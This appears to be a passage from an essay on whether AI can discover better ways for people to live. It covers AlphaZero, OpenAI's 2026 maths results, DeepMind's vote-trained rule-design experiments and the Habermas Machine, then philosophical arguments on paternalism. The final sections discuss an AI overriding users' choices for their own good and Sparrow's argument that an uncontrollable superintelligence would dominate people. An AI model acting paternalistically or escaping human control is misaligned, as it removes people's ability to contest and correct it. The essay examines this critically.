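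In each position, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and selects one. The researchers recorded the activity of its neural network, a long list of numbers, at each step of the chosen continuation and of an inferior one. They looked for sets of weights on those numbers that gave the chosen continuation a higher total than the inferior one at every step. They treated each set as a candidate concept, and kept as many weights as possible at zero so that the concept would be simple.

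Most candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also kept only concepts that patterns from AlphaZero's games captured better than patterns from human games did, which removed 27.1% of those left.

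Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve chess puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, without names or explanations, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
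| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% correct to 47%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advance weakened the black king, which made it worthwhile a few moves later to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a trade that chess players learn early not to make.

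Four people are too few to show how well champions in general could learn from AlphaZero, and Schut and colleagues present the result only as a proof of concept. The grandmasters did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Some of the later puzzles may have been easier. Seeing a dozen strange solutions may have taught the players to look for strange moves, without teaching them any particular concept. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games would have helped to separate these explanations. Because the filters kept only ideas that another program could learn from examples, the study cannot show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people cannot learn.

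### The mathematics of 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős had asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart for a given number of points on a flat sheet, and thought that a simple grid was close to the best arrangement. The model found a better one using tools from number theory, which geometers had considered far-fetched for this problem.

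The mathematician Thomas Bloom, quoted in The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, explains why people had missed the proof. Someone had to spend a long time on the problem, assume Erdős was wrong, think of moving the construction into number theory, and know a specialised branch of that subject. Plenty of mathematicians could do some of these things, but apparently nobody had done them all. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reports that a week after the proof became public, human researchers adapted its technique to disprove another major conjecture.

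On 6 October, OpenAI published solutions to at least 372 long-standing maths problems. It had given its model about 4,000, and the average solution used about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by its public models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). The solved problems included 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, according to a ranking cited in thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

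One of the solutions published that day was an algorithm for multiplying whole numbers. The method children learn takes about n² steps to multiply two n-digit numbers. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that takes about n log n. For million-digit numbers, leaving out constant factors, that is about 20 million steps instead of a trillion. Mathematicians had studied the problem closely, and experts widely believed n log n was the best possible. OpenAI's algorithm takes slightly fewer steps. The saving is too small to be of practical use, but a summary that thezvi reproduces ranks it as probably the most shocking result in the release.

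Later that month OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture implies that although a wave may become extremely concentrated for an instant, it is much more spread out at a typical moment. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in every dimension, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room a needle needs to turn around. The model produced the proof on 18 October, and the next day OpenAI had a version that a computer could check, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026).

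### Checking a result and understanding it

Experts missed these results, but they could check most of them by standards they already had, and they learned from many of them. The results therefore belong to the first grade of the unforeseeable, along with the wheeled suitcase, although a hundred-page proof, unlike the suitcase, is not clear at a glance.

Mathematicians can now know that a proof is right well before they understand it. *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how this happened with a conjecture that Aaronson had proposed with Andris Ambainis. Aaronson accepted the AI's proof before understanding it because the proof-checking program Lean had certified it and other experts had followed the argument. Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009. After OpenAI's model proved it, she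 spent weeks studying the proof with colleagues and then gave a three-hour public lecture on its main ideas.

Not every machine discovery becomes human knowledge in this way. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists use its predictions but, unlike Go players with AlphaGo, have not gained new intuitions about proteins from it.

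Even in mathematics, checking a proof does not show how important it is. On 24 November OpenAI published a long paper on multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. One of its intermediate steps solved a different problem, about how many logic gates a circuit needs to tell whether a list contains duplicates. Researchers had made almost no progress on such problems since the early 1970s, yet OpenAI did not announce the result. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* credits two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, with noticing it. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that Zamir thinks it may matter more than the paper's main result.

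Mathematicians agree almost completely about what counts as a proof but much less about the purpose of mathematics, and many also doubt that solving problems is the right goal. *Slopocalypse*, a critical blog post about the October release, treats solved problems as a proxy for new understanding. After an earlier OpenAI result, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest prizes in mathematics, warned in an open letter that AI companies might close off lines of inquiry without adding to understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues signed the letter. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians, and even those who expected AI to surpass them denied that mathematics would then be "solved".

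### Fixed tests of success

Go and mathematics each have a fixed test of success. The rules of Go determine who has won, and the conclusion of a proof either follows from its assumptions or does not. AlphaGo Zero could learn from millions of games because each one had a clear result. OpenAI could pick out good answers from its model's attempts at 4,000 problems because people and computers can check proofs.

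A clear test also helps people adopt what a machine finds. Brinkmann and colleagues had 1,155 people play a game in which they collected points by moving through a network. The best strategy was to accept three small losses early on to reach much larger gains. Only one of the 600 people in groups without machines discovered it. A learning algorithm found it in about five minutes, after 20,000 practice rounds.

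In 15 other groups, three of these machine players joined only the first of five generations. Each later player chose a teacher from the previous generation. Players could see each possible teacher's average score, and 87% chose the one with the highest. In nine of the groups, people were still using the strategy in the last generation. In computer simulations of this process, the better strategy failed to spread when scores were too noisy or learners could not tell who was doing better.

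People have no agreed score for ways of living. A community might be happier than its neighbours but less free, and observers would disagree about which was better off. Trials are also slow. If it takes 20 years to see how children turn out under a new kind of upbringing, 20,000 trials run one after another would take 400,000 years. Running them all at once would require 20,000 communities, and the machine could not use what it learned from one trial to improve the next.

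Trying a new way of living can also change the people who judge it. A Go player who comes to love a program's style will still lose if the moves are bad, but someone who comes to love a new kind of family has no such outside check on whether it is better.

Some parts of life have tests that nearly everyone accepts, such as how many infants die or how long patients wait for a kidney. The successes in Go and mathematics are much better evidence that a superintelligence would find improvements in these areas than in areas without such tests. Researchers can also create a test by choosing something to count, as they do in experiments where AI designs rules for groups of people, but others may disagree that it is the right thing to count.

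A superintelligence might still be very good at thinking of new ways to live. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture needed persistence and a wide knowledge of mathematics, and a system with similar persistence and a wide knowledge of law, medicine and anthropology might suggest arrangements that no specialist would consider. But if it proposed 4,000 new kinds of school, nobody could use a proof checker to find the few hundred worth having.

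## Experiments in which AI designed rules for groups of people

People can compare two arrangements by trying both and voting for the one they prefer. Researchers at Google DeepMind have used such votes to train an AI that designs rules for sharing money in a group. Designing these rules is much closer to the question of how people should live than Go or mathematics is, although the groups had four members and the games lasted less than an hour.

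### Mechanism design

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people who mostly look after themselves still produce a good result for the group. Kidney exchanges, auctions, taxes and voting systems are all mechanisms. The main difficulty is that the designer doesn't know what people want, and they may have reason to misreport it.

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a sealed-bid auction. Buyers have a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them if the winner pays their own bid, and a reason to exaggerate if the highest bidder gets the item at a price fixed in advance. A better rule gives the item to the highest bidder but charges them the second-highest bid. If a painting is worth £100 to Anna, she may as well bid £100. Bidding £90 would not lower the price she pays if she wins, and she might lose the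 painting to someone who bid £95. Bidding £110 would change the result only if the highest rival bid were between £100 and £110, and she would then pay more than the painting is worth to her.

Such neat solutions are rare. More than 40 years ago, economists worked out how to earn the most from selling a single item, but they have only partly solved the case of two items and two bidders. A neural network called RegretNet rediscovered the best designs where economists already knew them, and raised more revenue than earlier methods where they did not. But revenue is easy to measure, and people disagree much more about what a good way of sharing wealth should achieve.

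### The investment game

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem with a game for four players. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins each, depending on the group. The amounts stay the same throughout. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a shared fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players.

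The researchers compared three rules that correspond to familiar political views. The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone an equal share. The libertarian rule returns each player's own contribution plus 60%. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players in proportion to the fraction of their coins they gave, so a poor player who gives both of their coins gets as much as a rich player who gives all ten.

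Suppose the players start a round with 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins. The rich player contributes 5 and the poor players contribute everything they have. The 11 coins grow to 17.6.

| Rule | Rich player's payout | Each poor player's payout | Rich player's total, including 5 coins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 | 13.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

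The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund in proportion to the fraction of their coins that each player gave. The rich player gave half and each of the three poor players gave all, so the fractions add up to 3.5. The rich player therefore gets 0.5/3.5 of the fund, or about 2.5 coins, and each poor player gets 1/3.5, or about 5.0.

The poor players do best under this rule, but only while the rich player contributes. The rich player would finish the round with 10 coins instead of 7.5 by giving nothing. The fund would then be 9.6 coins, and each poor player's payout would fall to 3.2, the same as under the libertarian rule.

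Under equal shares, every player has a similar problem. Each coin a player contributes becomes 1.6 coins, but the player gets back only a quarter of that, or 0.4, so contributing helps the group but leaves the player with less. The libertarian rule removes the temptation to keep coins, since a player gets back the whole 1.6, but it does nothing about players starting with unequal amounts.

Koster and colleagues first watched 756 people play under these rules. Contributions fell over the ten rounds under equal shares. Under the libertarian rule, the rich player's contributions rose. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, poor players quickly learned to contribute but the rich player did not, and gave less when the others were poorer. A popular rule would have to give the poor majority a good return without discouraging the rich player from contributing.

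### Training an AI to win votes

An AI would need far more practice games than people could play with it, so the researchers built artificial players. They used records from about 4,000 earlier participants to train neural networks to predict how many coins a person would contribute next. The artificial players also needed a way to vote. In the earlier games, people's votes had depended most on how much they received compared with what they started with, so the chance that an artificial player would vote for rule A over rule B was:

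P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4 × (r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A is the player's payout under rule A divided by their starting coins, added up over ten rounds, and r_B is the same for rule B. If a player who starts each round with 2 coins receives 2 more coins in total under A, r_A exceeds r_B by 1 and the chance of voting for A is about 80%. A player who starts with 10 coins would need to receive 10 more under A to be equally likely to vote for it. An extra coin therefore raised a poor player's chance of voting for a rule more than a rich player's.

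The AI that designed the rule was another neural network. It calculated each of the four players' shares of the fund from the players' starting coins and contributions in the current round. It had no memory of earlier rounds. The researchers trained it to win votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had done best in a simulated tournament of simple rules. They adjusted it 10,000 times, using 2,048 simulated votes each time, or about 20 million votes in total.

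They then tested the finished rule on 2,508 new people. Each group played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, in random order, and voted on which to use for a final paid game. If three of the four chose the AI's rule, the group had a 75% chance of playing under it, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference. The AI's rule won 66.2% of the votes against equal shares, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule.

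The last result is the most informative because it compares the AI's rule with the liberal egalitarian rule, the best simple rule the researchers had. The AI's rule won 64.5% of the votes when everyone started with the same amount. When starting wealth was most unequal and sharing was hardest, it won only 47.4%, which was not reliably different from a tie, so the AI had found no clear improvement for those groups.

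### The rule it found

The AI's rule is broadly liberal egalitarian. It makes allowance for players' unequal starts, an idea popular on the political left, by paying them according to the fraction of their coins that they give. But it penalizes low contributions severely, returning almost nothing to anyone who gives less than about half of their coins. A rich player who put in two of their ten coins would lose nearly all of that money.

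Neither idea was new. Earlier experiments had shown that people will even pay to punish players who live off others' contributions. But none of the researchers' simple rules had combined the two ideas in this way. The combination is easy to state in a sentence or two, so it belongs to the first grade of the unforeseeable, improvements that are clear once stated.

Koster and colleagues also tested whether the AI needed to learn from people. They trained a second AI with artificial players that tried to earn as many coins as possible instead of imitating people. When starting wealth was unequal, this AI paid nearly everything to the poor players, who had three of the four votes. In games with real people, the rich player soon stopped contributing and the whole group earned less. Of 736 participants, 57.2% preferred the first AI's rule. The two rules did about equally well when everyone started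 with the same amount. The result shows that an AI with a wrong model of human behaviour can design a rule that harms the people it is meant to please.

In a final experiment, 61 people who had played the game before took the AI's role as referee. They practised for about an hour on artificial players and earned £2 for every vote they won. In games where the players started with 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins, the AI's rule won 62.4% of the votes. The human referees paid too little to poor players who contributed generously, and were less willing than the AI to give the rich player a low payout.

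The AI outperformed members of the public who had only an hour of practice as referees, while it had trained on 20 million simulated votes. The human referees did have a lifetime's experience of fairness and, unlike the AI, could remember earlier rounds. But the result does not show that the AI would beat an economist who had studied the game for a year.

### Starting without a rival rule

The researchers had chosen the rule that the AI trained against, which might have steered it towards their own ideas. In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this influence by starting with a rule that divided the fund at random. Each group played two games under the same rule and voted for the one they preferred. The games differed only because of chance and the players' choices, but the researchers could still learn from the votes what kinds of results people liked.

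The researchers used these votes to improve their artificial players, trained a new version of the rule in contests against itself, and recruited more people to play under it. The rule stopped improving after seven rounds, which involved 1,656 participants and cost about $40,000 in total. In a fresh test against the liberal egalitarian rule, it won 54.3% of the votes, a result that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

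The rule was similar to the earlier AI's, although the researchers used only about a quarter as many games. It also became stricter during training. In one test case, where the poor players each gave 2 of their 8 coins and the rich player gave nothing, the rich player received about 17% of the fund under the fourth version of the rule and 6.1% under the seventh. Two different starting points led to much the same rule, which suggests that it reflects how people play this game more than what the researchers expected. The evidence is modest because both studies used the same game and shared several researchers.

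Balaguer and colleagues also found that people behaved differently as the rule changed. Artificial players trained on the early games predicted later ones less and less accurately. An AI designing new rules therefore has to keep observing people under them, even while the rules are still bad, because records of how people behaved under the old rules are not enough. Bad rules cost participants a little money in an online game, but they could do serious harm if they governed housing or the care of children. The researchers say their current method is suitable only where such exploration is safe.

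### Keeping a common pool going

The investment fund started afresh in every round, so a bad round did no lasting damage. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) used a harder game in which players could destroy the resource they depended on.

The game starts with a pool of 200 units, which the instructions describe as flowers in a field. In each round, a rule called the "manager" divides some or all of the pool among four players. Each player keeps as much as they like and returns the rest, which grows by 40%. The pool can never exceed 200 units, and it cannot recover if it reaches zero.

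If the manager hands out the whole pool, the players can keep about 29% of it every round without shrinking it, because the 71% they return grows back to the original size. Together they get about 57 coins a round, or nearly 2,300 over 40 rounds. If everyone keeps half instead, they get 100 coins in the first round, but the pool shrinks by 30% every round, so they would never get more than 333 coins in total, however long the game lasted. But each player still does better in the short run by keeping more and letting the others replenish the pool.

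The researchers tested three simple rules. One gave everyone an equal share, another gave players shares in proportion to what they had returned in the previous round, and a mixed rule was halfway between the two. In a fourth condition, an AI set the shares. The researchers had trained it on artificial players to maximise the total number of coins people kept, and it could use information from earlier in the game. The first experiment had 640 participants, with 40 groups of four in each condition.

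Under equal shares, players usually let the pool collapse. The proportional rule often kept it going, but permanently shut out most of the group. A player who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next, and then had nothing to return. In 60% of these games at least one player was still active at the end, but no game ended with all four active.

Players under the AI kept about 150% more coins than players under the proportional rule, which was the best of the simple rules on this measure. Their earnings were also more equal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, and is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has nearly everything. It was just over 0.2 under the AI and just under 0.4 under the proportional rule. It was even lower under the equal and mixed rules, but mainly because nobody earned much.

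The AI was less successful at keeping everyone in the game. At least one player was still active at the end of 65% of its games. All four were still active in 55% of those, or about 36% of all its games, compared with 30% under the mixed rule. The AI's main advantage over the mixed rule was therefore that people earned more.

Its policy was strict when the pool was low and generous when it was full. If a player kept too much, the AI typically gave them nothing for one to five rounds and then made a large offer. The punishment was short enough for the player to recover, and the offer gave them something to return. Game theorists had found that similar strategies, in which a player punishes and then quickly forgives, succeed in simpler two-player games.

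### A simpler rule that people liked better

Nobody could easily explain the AI's full policy to the players, so the researchers looked for a simple rule that behaved in a similar way. They kept the mixture of equal and proportional shares but made it depend on the size of the pool, R. The part of the pool that the manager divides equally is:

w = (R / 200)^22

When the pool is full, everyone gets an equal share. At 190 units, the manager divides only about 32% equally and the rest in proportion to what the players returned in the previous round. The equal portion falls to about 10% at 180 units and less than 1% at 160. This steep drop matters because a player who has dropped out needs a large offer to contribute again, and the manager can make one only when the pool is nearly full.

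In a second experiment, players earned about as much under this rule as under the AI, and their earnings were more equal. The researchers then retrained the AI on all the games they had collected and compared it with the simple rule again, with 80 groups playing under each. Players earned more under the new AI, but their earnings were less equal. They clearly preferred the simple rule, rating it as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and said they would rather play under it again.

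The researchers trained the AI to increase the players' total earnings, and it did, but the players still liked the other rule better. Total earnings were a poor measure of what they wanted. An AI that designed a whole society to maximise some measure of well-being could make the same mistake on a much larger scale.

But the comparison was not quite fair to the AI. Players read in the instructions that under the simple rule the manager would share widely when there were many flowers, and reward those who had returned most when there were few. They read only that the AI manager aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Players may have preferred the simple rule partly because they knew how it worked, though that would still be a good reason to want rules that people can explain.

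People can also benefit from an AI's discovery without putting the AI in charge. Here, the AI found a successful policy, and the researchers studied it, wrote down its main idea as a simple rule and tested that rule separately. They could do this because the idea was simple enough for them to recognise. Chess grandmasters learned from AlphaZero in a similar way.

A fourth experiment tested whether the results depended on players' inexperience. Another 80 groups played three games in a row, either under the retrained AI or under the proportional rule. Players under the AI earned more with each game. Those under the proportional rule earned less with each game, even though their instructions now said that the field would last indefinitely if everyone kept 29%.

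### Rules tested on simulated people

The best-known attempt to design taxes with AI used no human players in its main experiment. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the AI Economist, which set taxes in a computer game where simulated people gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses. Some were better builders and could earn more. The AI chose the tax rate for each income bracket and divided the revenue equally among everyone. Its developers trained it to maximise total income multiplied by a measure of equality.

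Some of the results were realistic. The AI's tax rates agreed with a well-known economic theory, and the simulated people specialised in different jobs and learned to avoid tax by moving income from one year to another. But the AI set tax rates above 50% at every level of income, and up to 80% for people on low incomes. Poor people could still have received more than they paid, because the revenue was shared equally among everyone. Even so, Tacchetti and colleagues think few governments would consider such a plan.

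The simulated workers cared only about income and effort, so the AI could not learn how real people would react to keeping 20% of a low wage. Some might work less than the model predicted, and others might vote the government out. Copying human behaviour helps, as Democratic AI showed, but designers need a good model of how people behave under a new rule before they can design it. They can't collect the data for that model until people have lived under the rule.

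*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) used language models instead of people as buyers and sellers in a small market, and changed only the rules of trade. The models achieved 88.6% of the possible gains when a central system collected everyone's secret offers and matched them, but 56.4% when they bargained in random pairs. The rules made a large difference in this experiment, and simulating a market with language models is an inexpensive way to compare them.

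Results varied widely between models. One Gemini model achieved all of the possible gains with central matching but only 35.2% in a market where traders arrived one at a time, while a Claude model did much better in that market than with central matching. A government might therefore choose different rules depending on which model it used to test them. These were not the strongest models of 2026, and results from better ones may differ less. Even matching results would not prove that people would behave the same way.

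### Helping groups agree

Sharing out coins gives every player a score, but most political disagreements have no such score. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues trained a system to help people agree on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). They called it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they could discuss things under ideal conditions.

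About five people each write a short paragraph giving their opinion. A language model drafts many statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions to choose the best ones. The participants then rank a few drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner, and the system uses these criticisms to revise it. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

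The study had 5,734 participants, all in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups of six, one randomly chosen member acted as the mediator. The researchers trained the mediators and paid them a generous bonus for each statement their group preferred. Participants chose the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%. The AI's statements were about 20 words longer on average, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the statements summarised opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

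The process also brought opinions closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a group that split 80 to 20 scored 60. Scores rose after people used the Habermas Machine, but not when they only read one another's opinions. The researchers replicated the main findings in an online citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

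A lead of 56% to 44% over amateur mediators is modest. The system also had a much easier task than finding a new way of living, since it combined opinions that the participants already had. The experiment does show that people can recognise a statement as their own view even when none of them wrote it. However, the participants gave up nothing by approving a paragraph, and they might disagree again if they had to decide who would pay for a policy.

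Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, argue that the system's speed and its possible use with very large groups matter more than outperforming human mediators. Their example is again kidney transplants. After complaints about how the United States allocated donated kidneys, consultations with patients, doctors and the public produced a new formula with ten factors. Doctors and patients widely praised the formula, but the process took 20 years.

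A faster process would still depend on its designers' choices. An earlier version of the Habermas Machine could weigh everyone's predicted approval equally, or consider only the person who disliked a statement most. These methods can select different statements from the same opinions. The later system first weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, then gave minorities extra weight after people had written their criticisms. Some people would welcome this extra weight and others would call it unfair.

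*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that a system designed to produce consensus may conflict with people's freedom to deliberate for themselves. On Volpe's reading, Habermas never thought that discussion should be organised to end in agreement. The paper itself argues that approval of the final statement is not enough, and that people should be able to trace and challenge how the system used their contributions. Someone might endorse a well-written summary without noticing that it had left out their main argument.

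### From a half-hour game to a society

In the investment game, the AI searched a wider range of rules than the researchers had, because their simple rules all came from a formula with two adjustable numbers, while the AI could choose almost any way of dividing the fund. This is evidence for the discovery claim, though only for problems with a clear score. People supplied that score every time, by telling the AI to win votes, maximise coins or produce statements that a group would approve, so none of these systems had to work out which goals were worth pursuing.

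Votes were a better goal than coins in one respect, because people could consider whatever mattered to them when they voted. But a majority can vote for a rule that treats a minority badly. In Democratic AI, Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest adding protections to the AI's goal, like those in a government's constitution. The designers would then have to decide whom to protect and how strongly.

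The stakes were also very small. Participants in the 2022 experiments lived in Britain or the United States, played with strangers for 20 to 30 minutes, and earned up to £8. A new way of life can change the values people use to judge it, but half an hour is too short for that, so a vote at the end is fairly good evidence of which rule suited the values players already had. But since players voted after trying both rules, the experiments cannot show whether rules work better when people choose them before living under them.

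People would have more reason to cheat if the rules governed their actual income. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants who knew an AI was learning from their behaviour might act differently to influence the rules. They also warn that artificial players that imitate past behaviour will not reproduce sudden changes in a whole group. For example, few people had a reason to buy a telephone until enough others owned one, and records from before that point would not have predicted how quickly telephones then spread.

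In the Democratic AI experiments, the players did not know whether a human or an AI had designed the rules. Koster and colleagues accept that some might have voted for the human referees if they had known. More recent evidence is mixed. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) describes a similar game in which three people played with a computer-controlled player, labelled as either a human or an AI. The group's behaviour predicted how much people cooperated, but the label did not. However, a fellow player has much less power than whoever designs the rules. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI in public deliberation, reports a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if an AI would run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. That study did not show participants what the AI could do, so it measured only their expectations.

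The researchers do not think their results justify letting AI govern. Koster and colleagues reject "AI government", in which AI systems make policy without human intervention. They present Democratic AI as a way to develop policies, and would leave elected representatives to decide whether to adopt them. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the field as largely at the proof-of-concept stage, and report that its researchers do not consider AI-designed rules ready for real use, especially for redistributing wealth or managing public health.

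## Moral arguments about being ruled for one's own good

A superintelligence might make far fewer mistakes than the AI systems that designed rules for small groups. No machine would be right every time, but imagining one that always knew what was good for people helps separate objections to bad rulers from objections to having any ruler.

### Mill's two arguments for liberty

Mill argued that society may force an adult to do something, or to stop, only to prevent harm to others. The adult's own good is not a sufficient reason. Philosophers now call this the harm principle. Under this principle, friends can plead with a heavy drinker, but nobody may force him to stop for his own sake. The authorities may punish a policeman who is drunk on duty, because other people depend on him.

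Mill thought the strongest argument against public interference in someone's private life was that the public would probably do it badly. People judge their own interests when they vote on conduct that affects them, but when they vote on how somebody else should live, they are at best guessing what is good for that person and often only expressing their own distaste. One of his examples is the Puritans, who suppressed theatres and nearly all other public amusements wherever they were strong enough.

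This argument could fail for a superintelligence, which might know a person's interests better than that person does and have no distaste to express. Mill also argued that people are too different to follow one pattern. In *On Liberty* he wrote that a man cannot get a coat to fit unless it is made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and that fitting him with a life is no easier. A superintelligence could meet this objection by learning what suits each person.

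Mill also argued that making choices develops the person who makes them. His chapter on individuality in *On Liberty* gives three reasons not to follow custom blindly. Other people's experience may be too narrow, or they may have misunderstood it. Their conclusions may be correct for them but unsuitable for someone else. And even when a custom is good and suits them, people who follow it only because it is the custom make no choice, so they get no practice in judging or wanting what is best. If people follow a machine's advice instead of custom, the first two reasons weaken as the advice improves, but the third remains. Mill accepted that someone might stay on a good path without ever using their judgement, but asked what their "comparative worth as a human being" would be.

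One idea in this third reason is that judgement, like a muscle, weakens without use. A superintelligence could prevent this by leaving people enough hard decisions to stay in practice. The other idea is that individuality is itself part of a good life, and good guidance cannot replace it. But Mill was a utilitarian who declined to rely on abstract rights. If choosing is only one part of a good life, other parts may sometimes outweigh it, and a ruler that was always right would know when. It would presumably let people choose their own careers and spouses, but it might stop someone from taking a drug that would leave them unable to choose anything else. Mill's second argument therefore implies only that a perfectly wise ruler would seldom interfere.

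### Soft and hard paternalism

In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished two kinds of paternalism. Soft paternalism protects people from choices that are not really their own, such as those made while drunk, without knowing an important fact, or in response to a threat. Hard paternalism overrides the informed and voluntary choices of competent adults. Feinberg accepted the soft kind and rejected the hard kind.

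In Mill's example of an unsafe bridge, an officer may grab a man who is about to step onto it if there is no time to warn him, because the man wants to cross the river, not fall into it. If the man knows that the bridge is dangerous and wants to take the risk, the officer should let him cross.

A superintelligence would make this distinction harder to apply, because compared with it everyone is ignorant of important facts. Suppose a woman takes a job in another city, and an AI has correctly predicted that she will be lonely there. If her ignorance makes the choice less than voluntary, soft paternalism would allow the AI to stop her, and by the same reasoning it could stop almost anyone from doing almost anything. The natural answer is that the AI should tell her what it predicts. The officer grabs the man only because there is no time to talk, and an AI would usually have time. If she hears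 the prediction and goes anyway, stopping her would be hard paternalism.

Telling people the facts works only if they can understand them. If the reasons against a choice are beyond human understanding, people will always be ignorant of them, and if that ignorance counted as incompetence, every adult would permanently have the status of a child. Feinberg asked only that a choice be voluntary enough, with a stricter standard for riskier or less reversible choices. It seems reasonable to set that standard by what human adults can know, since no human choice would pass a standard set by what a superintelligence knows.

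Developers of current AI systems face a milder form of this problem. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, asks when a system may resist what a user wants now for the sake of the user's longer-term good. It also asks whether individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions should define flourishing. A chatbot that refuses to plan a crash diet hardly limits anyone's freedom, because the user can get a plan elsewhere. The refusal would matter much more if the same system also ran the shops and clinics.

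### Sparrow's argument that a friendly AI would be a master

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be a terrible outcome even with the kindest of owners. The argument relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, and its steps are roughly these:

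1. People are free only if nobody dominates them.
2. One agent dominates another if it is able to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that the other could make.
3. Power to interfere is arbitrary unless the people subject to it can effectively contest how the powerful agent uses it.
4. A superintelligence would be able to interfere in people's choices, and they could not effectively contest what it did.
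5. A superintelligence would therefore dominate people, however friendly it was, and they would not be free.

People who think of freedom as the absence of interference will reject the first step. They consider a person free as long as nobody obstructs them, even if someone more powerful could do so at any time. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies Pettit's theory to AI, points out that this view overlooks control without interference. A slave who expects the master to step in will act as the master wants, so the master can control the slave without ever stepping in. People who lived with a superintelligence might likewise learn to want only what it would allow.

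The third step explains why Pettit does not regard every law as domination. Taxes interfere with people's choices, but citizens of a democracy can contest them in public debate, and the government has to consider their interests as they see them. Sparrow adds that citizens who remain unconvinced must be able to stop the government, as a last resort by overthrowing it. A friendly AI might consult everyone and do only what they asked, but it would do so by choice, and people could do nothing if it stopped.

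The fourth step is an assumption Sparrow takes from writers on superintelligence, who generally expect such a machine to be able to defeat human attempts to limit its power. If people could reliably control the machine, it would not dominate them, though the people controlling it might dominate others. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz has raised that worry about personalised AI advisers, which the powerful could use to manipulate users. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that following the proposed design should rule out interference by third parties. Users would still need a way to check that the company had followed it.

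Designers might try to build an AI that could never want to harm people. Sparrow distinguishes an AI that never will act against people's interests from one that cannot, and thinks only the second would leave people free. But making an AI's motives unchangeable would also lock in its idea of people's interests, which might be wrong or become outdated. If the AI can change its motives, people depend on its continuing goodwill, and if it cannot, they have to live with any mistake in them. Sparrow also doubts that a machine with such limits would be an agent, or genuinely intelligent. This objection is less convincing, because most people could not bring themselves to want to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents.

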